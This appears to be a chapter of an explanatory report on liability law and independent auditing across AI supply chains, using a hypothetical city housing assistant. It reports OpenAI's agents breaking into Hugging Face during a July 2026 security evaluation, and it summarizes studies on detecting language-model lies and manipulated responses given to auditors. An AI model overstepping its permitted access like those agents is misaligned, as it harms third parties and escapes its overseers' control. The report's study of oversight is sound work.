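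The tenant might still get nothing. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files. Losing a tenancy is none of these, so she would probably need a medical diagnosis of psychological harm, and compensation for distress varies between countries. She would also have to persuade a court that bad advice is a defect in software. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that printing a wrong health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. An AI system that generates an answer for one person differs from a printed column, but the directive's introduction excludes information as such from the definition of a product. For most of her losses, the tenant would depend on national negligence rules.

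### Court cases about different links in the chain

Courts outside the EU have started to decide which companies in a chain people can sue. The easiest case is a company that puts a chatbot on its own website. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. Another page of the website gave the correct rule, but the tribunal did not accept this as a defence because the customer had no reason to trust one page over another. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply well to a tenant whom the housing assistant wrongly told to leave. It applies less well if the assistant merely failed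 to mention court orders, and a city may have legal immunities that an airline lacks.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says that screening tools from Workday, a vendor that serves many employers, rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, since they had allegedly handed it the task of rejecting applicants. The judge dismissed the theory that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate. For other suppliers, the agency theory probably matters most where their software makes a choice that the customer would otherwise have made.

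Suppliers further up the chain may also be liable. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 14-year-old boy in Florida had killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on the company's app. His mother sued the company and Google, which she said had contributed the underlying model. In May 2025 a federal judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and let the claim against Google as a component supplier continue. The mother had alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its model into the app. This basis for liability is wider than the EU's rule on defective components, because it can cover a supplier whose part works properly until someone combines it with others. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

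California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after incidents that included the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a security evaluation in July. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. The suit doesn't depend on any customer's use of a product. If the state wins, a model company could be liable for how it tests a model as well as for what it sells.

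Since January 2026, another California law, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to every company in the chain, so the integrator could not defend itself by arguing that nobody chose the words the tenant read. AB 316 does not remove other defences, and the integrator could still argue that its prompt did not cause the harm, that the model company was partly at fault, or that nobody could have foreseen the answer.

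Foreseeability may become the main dispute. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that users could not foresee many AI errors unless the system is explainable. Blycha and colleagues answer that negligence law, like Thompson's moral standard, requires people to foresee only the kind of harm. On that view, an AI system's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. Their argument is stronger for the housing assistant, because the integrator's tests would have shown that it sometimes left out important law.

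### Which layer American statutes reach

Some American legislatures have imposed duties in advance, but mostly at opposite ends of the pipeline.

| Law | Who must act | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
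| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of such models | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring tools | Obtain a yearly bias audit; publish a summary; notify applicants | Enforced since July 2023 |

The three state laws cover developers at the model layer and aim mainly to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a weapon. Illinois goes furthest, as the first state to require outside audits of these developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in July 2026. But the model company could comply with all three laws without ever checking what its model tells tenants.

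New York City's law applies at the other end of the pipeline, where an employer uses a tool on applicants. The law requires an audit that divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the most selected group. If 20% of women and 25% of men are selected, women's ratio is 0.8. This ratio measures the combined effect of every layer, including interactions that no supplier would find alone. However, it does not show which layer caused a gap, the audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, and the law sets no minimum ratio. The law also makes the employer responsible for an audit that may depend on the vendor's data.

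None of these four laws imposes duties on the companies in the middle of the pipeline, even though the search company, the safety company and the integrator made many of the choices that affected the tenant.

### When a buyer distrusts its supplier's control

Supply-chain laws generally assume that a model company's continuing involvement helps its customers, but the United States Department of Defense has treated that involvement as a danger. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

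Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. According to a November report by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

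Any buyer of a hosted model could share the Pentagon's concern, since a supplier that can correct a fault can also change the model's values without the buyer's consent. But Anthropic openly stated the restrictions it wanted, so the Pentagon could reject them and look for another supplier. A city faces more risk from an unannounced change. Notice of changes and a right to keep the old version for a time would protect the city better than using a supplier with no influence over the model, since that supplier could not repair faults.

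### What contracts can move

Companies can shift many of these costs between themselves. Under Article 25, a contract can leave the original provider with its duties even when another company puts its name on the system. Under the Product Liability Directive, a company cannot contract out of liability to the injured person, but it can agree with its business partners on who ultimately pays.

Suppose the tenant does obtain a diagnosis, and a court awards her €60,000 against the integrator. The integrator shows that the search company's ranker was also defective and that the search company should bear half, or €30,000. If their contract caps the search company's liability at a year's fees of €8,000, and national law upholds the cap, the integrator bears the other €52,000. The tenant still gets her money as long as the integrator is solvent, but the cap cuts the search company's share by almost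 three quarters, which weakens its financial reason to fix the ranker. Which suppliers have a financial reason to prevent harm therefore depends on their contracts as well as the statutes.

The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. Schnurr argues in *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* that such terms could make information sharing common practice. They would help a small integrator know what to ask for. A large model company could still refuse the terms, because they are voluntary and Article 25 leaves the details of each agreement to the parties.

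### The housing assistant under EU law

The following would be the main duties and gaps if the tenant's city were in the EU, its assistant were not high-risk, and the new liability rules were in force there.

| Party | Duty | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Document the model and tell the integrator about its capabilities and limits | No duty to disclose which answers its raters preferred, or to test advice to tenants |
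| Search company and safety company | Pay for covered damage if a defective component made the assistant defective | No duty to explain the ranking or the labels before harm occurs |
| Integrator | Make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system; pay for covered damage if the assistant is defective | No duty under the AI Act to test the whole pipeline or keep logs |
| City | Support its staff in learning about AI; take on the integrator's duties if it counts as the provider | No duty under the AI Act to monitor the advice or explain it to the tenant |

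None of the rules in this table prohibits the integrator's instruction to suggest mediation first, the cut-off after five passages, the preference for conciliatory answers, or the ranking of the integrator's instructions above the tenant's. The law usually regulates such choices only through their effects. For example, anti-discrimination law might apply if the assistant served one ethnic group worse than others, but tenants as such are not a protected group. Ranking is a partial exception, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommendation systems and the reasons for their relative importance. This requirement covers the weights in a social media feed, but not the search index behind a city's housing advice.

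Some of this freedom is desirable. A law that set the number of passages would soon be outdated, and few people would want a regulator to approve every sentence of a system prompt. The more serious gap is that for systems outside the high-risk list, the AI Act does not require anyone to write these choices down or justify them to the people they affect.

### Who should carry the main legal duty

There is a good case for leaving the main duty with the organisation that uses the system on people. The tenant knows the city and can complain to it. The city knows what residents will use the assistant for, and it alone can decide not to offer one. If the law divided the duty among five organisations, each could spend its effort proving that the fault lay in another's part.

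Reed and colleagues accept much of this, but argue that a user cannot manage risks it has no means of discovering. (They call an organisation in the city's position a "user" and one in the integrator's a "deployer".) Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or may not realise that they have created a risk. Reed and colleagues propose keeping the regulated user primarily responsible and giving suppliers duties that reflect their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft, which sells AI services to such users, funded the research, and an arrangement that leaves the customer primarily responsible suits a large supplier. But the argument about knowledge doesn't depend on who funded the research, and the housing example supports it, because the city could not have discovered how the safety company counted split votes unless somebody told it.

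A shared scheme seems better, provided that the city remains the tenant's single point of contact. The most useful duties to share are the ones Article 25 already lists: providing documentation, disclosing known failures and giving access for testing. The EU could extend these duties to any system that a public body uses to advise people about their homes, health or income, whether or not it counts as high-risk. It could also remove the exception for suppliers that simply prohibit such uses. Suppliers would object to the cost, and Schnurr warns that an expansive reading of the rules on modification could discourage companies from improving their systems. But telling a customer about a known failure costs little and needn't trigger a new assessment. The strongest reason to put these terms in legislation is that a small city has little chance of negotiating them with a large model company.

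## Auditing the whole pipeline from outside

A right to examine suppliers' systems is of little use unless someone independent uses it. An auditor compares a system with a stated standard and reports the result to people who can act on it. Suppose the city hires auditors with no ties to the companies behind the housing assistant. They could examine the model, a single component or the finished application, but each choice would leave something out.

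### Model, component and application audits

A model audit sends test questions to the language model alone. It might find that the model explains eviction law well, but it would miss a system prompt that discourages legal advice. A component audit examines one layer, such as the classifier, usually while keeping the others unchanged. It can count how many of the tenants' questions the classifier blocks, but it doesn't follow the rest through the pipeline. An application audit sends questions to the finished assistant and judges the answers. It would show that tenants aren't told about court orders, but it wouldn't explain why.

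*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole system from a test of one part. Even auditors who try to look beyond the model can make this error. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits of how AI systems fit together. Many equated a model's accuracy with the performance of the whole system. About two-thirds proposed a method without applying an existing one, only a quarter discussed involving outside vendors, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard. The review's database search ended in November 2024 and favoured academic work, so it probably missed audits that companies commission privately.

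Faults that arise from how parts work together require a test of the whole system. Aviation has had audits of this kind since the 1960s, but Davis and colleagues found no comparable requirement for AI. Such audits do not guarantee safety. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after control software went into service without adequate review and pilots had not learned to counter its errors.

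### Cascades

Neumann and Singh argue that auditors should study the cascade, meaning how effects build up as components and the organisations that control them interact. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply to match. A moment of stress leads to a formal report, although each part may have worked as its maker intended.

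Neumann and Singh describe five kinds of transformation that components can make. All five could occur in the housing assistant.

| Transformation | Effect | Housing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentative | Adds information or abilities | The retriever supplies passages about evictions |
| Behavioural | Changes how the model handles information | Post-training favours conciliation; the prompt puts mediation first |
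| End-user contextual | Brings in information about the user | The software adds the tenant's earlier messages |
| Restrictive | Removes or suppresses something | The classifier blocks messages; the prompt rules out legal advice |
| Presentational | Changes format or order | A template shortens answers to fit a phone screen |

One layer can make several kinds of transformation. The retriever and ranker add five passages but also withhold thirty-five, so an auditor who classed them only as augmentative might never ask what they left out. Checking every layer for all five kinds of transformation is safer.

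A later layer of the pipeline can undo a repair to an earlier one. Suppose the integrator fixes the ranker, and the model now mentions court orders in its last sentence. If the template cuts off that sentence, the tenant still won't read it, even though separate audits could pass both the ranker and the template.

The paper surveys existing audits and proposes research directions, but it does not test an audit method, so it provides no evidence that looking for cascades finds more failures or is worth the effort. The experiments on combined layers support the paper's premise that combinations matter, but they don't show that outside auditors could find the failures in practice.

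### Levels of access

The access that companies grant limits what auditors can find out. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) says that outside researchers typically have only a system's outputs, while a company's own staff can inspect everything. Third-party auditors usually have a level of access between the two.

| Access | Questions it can answer | Questions it leaves open |
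|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black-box") | How often do answers omit court orders? Do Spanish speakers get worse answers? | Which layers are responsible? |
| Logs and prompts ("grey-box") | Did the passage on court orders reach the model? What did the prompt tell it to do? | Why does the model favour conciliation? |
| Model internals ("white-box") | Does the model's internal activity match the answer that the supplier reported? | Who chose the training examples, and why? |

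Even with complete access to a model, the auditors could not tell who made a decision, because the model's weights do not record who approved the training data. They would need choice records, minutes or interviews, which a supplier could provide without revealing its weights.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much an auditor gains from access to a model. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each network's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could access.

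One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. For all but the smallest auditing networks, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs. The city's auditors could also compare English and Spanish answers without seeing the model's internals. If the assistant omits court orders in 20% of answers in both languages, the difference they measure has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points with 100 questions in each language and 1.8 points with 1,000.

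Outputs alone did not help with another task, detecting whether a developer had secretly replaced the model's response with its response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored an auditing network by the probability that it would rank a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one. When the network saw only the final prediction, its score stayed at about 0.5, no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Full access raised the average score by about 0.19. A supplier might similarly give the city's auditors a better-behaved model. The auditors could make this harder, but not rule it out, by disguising their questions as ordinary traffic.

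Access to internal activity helped auditing networks detect lies by four open language models, but only under some conditions. The score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal activity, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. On kinds of lies the networks had not trained on, the average score was only 0.67, even with all the data and full access, and more access sometimes made the results worse. An auditor who does not know what kind of deception to expect should therefore not rely on such a detector. The other two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, so their exact figures may not carry over to large systems.

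Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies, so that readers know how far to trust a result. They put the best current practice at the lowest level. Only the highest level would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, and the top two are not yet feasible. Although several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from more auditing, they are frank about how little assurance current audits give.

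### What companies disclose

Auditors can learn something from what companies disclose before they ask for access. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and AI21 Labs scored 66. Amazon scored 39, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, while Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14. Disclosure also varied widely by topic.

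| Topic | Average share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% |
| How people use the model | 25% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Rules for the model's behaviour | 67% |
| Release, including versions and changes | 69% |
| Safeguards for customers and products | 75% |

Companies therefore disclose least about the layer integrators are least able to test. They are more open about changes, and all 13 publish a change log. But six (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) had no public protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which makes it harder for an auditor to tell which model an old result describes.

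The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall overstates the decline in openness because 55 of the indicators were new and only nine had stayed the same. Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

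A total score can mislead an auditor with a specific question. xAI scored 14 overall but met three of the four indicators on rules for the model's behaviour, which include disclosure of a system prompt. The Index also covers only model companies, so the city could not use it to assess its search company, safety company or integrator.

The December 2025 edition is still the latest. Partnership on AI has since published a separate report on how 13 model providers document their models' effects after release, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

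An integrator that builds on an open model may not get better documentation. For *Navigating Uncertainties* (2026), Tang, Li and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who document generative models on open platforms. The developers were unsure what they ought to disclose, how to measure properties such as bias, and who in the supply chain should do the documenting. Earlier research had mostly blamed poor documentation on a lack of time and support, which an employer could fix, but these developers often did not know what an adequate document would contain. The interviews can't establish how common that is.

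Other developers also modify open models after release. Tang and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuned versions often had sparser documentation than the originals, and an industry study in which some versions were 21 times as likely as their parent models to produce toxic text. If the housing assistant ran on a fine-tuned open model, its auditors should not treat the original developer's document as a description of the fine-tuned version.

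### The steps of an audit

The auditors could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the question and the standard.
2. List the layers and who controls each one.
3. Obtain the version of each layer and the choice record.
4. Test the whole assistant with the settings that residents use.
5. Vary the layers that they can vary, separately and together.
6. Report what they could not examine.
7. Set the events that require a new audit.

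A long dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, shows why the standard has to be set before the audit. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was biased against Black defendants because its false alarm rates differed by race. Its developer replied that the tool was fair because its scores were calibrated across groups. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same data if nobody has specified what fairness means. The city might require that at least 95% of answers to eviction questions mention court orders, and that the rates for English and Spanish differ by no more than three points. The integrator should not choose the standard alone, since it could pick one it already meets.

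The auditors can use the same swaps as an investigator tracing a harmful answer, without waiting for a complaint. They can probably vary the prompt, the cut-off and the threshold, but not the model's training. Their report should state that limit, because a reader could otherwise assume the training was sound.

Such limits arose when three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the dates they covered and stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.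 These disclosures help readers judge how far to rely on the findings. The Decoder reports that METR, the evaluation organisation where two of the three work, has since argued that finding root causes requires running all the models involved, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff, which could take weeks or months.

An audit also needs an expiry rule, since results can change while the model's name stays the same, as they did in Facchini's study. Brundage and colleagues recommend stating the assumptions behind each finding and letting the finding lapse when one of them fails. For the housing assistant, the triggers could be a new model, prompt, ranker or classifier, a change in eviction law, a large addition to the index, or a complaint from a tenant who lost her home. Matters that change more slowly, such as who can stop a launch, could be reviewed yearly.

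### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies object that auditors could leak trade secrets. This is a real risk, since outsiders can learn a lot about a model from its outputs alone and can use them to train a competing model. But companies already show confidential material to financial auditors and potential buyers, and Davis and colleagues note that inspectors of medical devices get full access to the systems they audit. A supplier can let a few auditors read sensitive records on its premises under a confidentiality agreement, then publish a redacted report. Auditors should also request only what their question requires. For example, they don't need a model's weights to measure a gap between languages.

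Security can justify withholding safety prompts from the public, but it is a weaker reason to withhold them from auditors. Companies also sometimes overstate the conflict between security and disclosure. Anthropic and Google cite security when they decline to disclose some information, yet Wan and colleagues found that both describe how they protect their models from theft, which is also a security matter.

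The amount of work depends on the depth of the audit. Running 200 questions once, then five more times with one layer changed each time, produces 1,200 answers. A lawyer who reads one a minute would need 20 hours. Examining logs, interviewing staff and testing combinations would take much more work. Cities that use the same safety company could share an audit of its labels, but each would still need to test its own combination of layers.

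### Is it enough to test the outputs?

A more fundamental objection is that a pipeline affects people through its outputs. The tenant sees only an answer, never an embedder or a reward model. It may not matter how the layers produce good answers, and documentation will not help her if the answers are bad.

The argument for outside audits is largely right about detecting harm. Testing the finished assistant covers all the layers working together, including interactions that nobody thought to list. It needs little cooperation from suppliers, and for comparing how the assistant treats different groups, it can work about as well as an audit with full access. Auditors who read every policy but never asked the assistant an eviction question would have done a worse job than those who tested its answers. Output tests can still miss rare cases and deliberate manipulation.

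Auditors who see only a system's answers may not be able to tell how to repair a harm. Suppose two cities' assistants each omit court orders from 30% of their answers. In one, the ranker drops the passages that mention the orders, and in the other, the prompt tells the model not to discuss the law. The answers could be identical, but the first city would need to change its ranker and the second its prompt. Good answers can also depend on an embedder that offsets the model's bias, and auditors who saw only the answers would not know to warn the city that replacing the model could make them worse.

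An outside auditor also cannot tell from the outputs who chose an instruction. The one in the second city might have come from the integrator, a city official worried about lawsuits, or a template that nobody had reviewed. The council would have different questions in each case, and would need dated prompts and approvals to know whom to ask.

The city's contract could therefore let auditors test the assistant's answers at any time and without notice. It could also let them open the logs and choice records when a test fails, a layer changes or a tenant reports serious harm.
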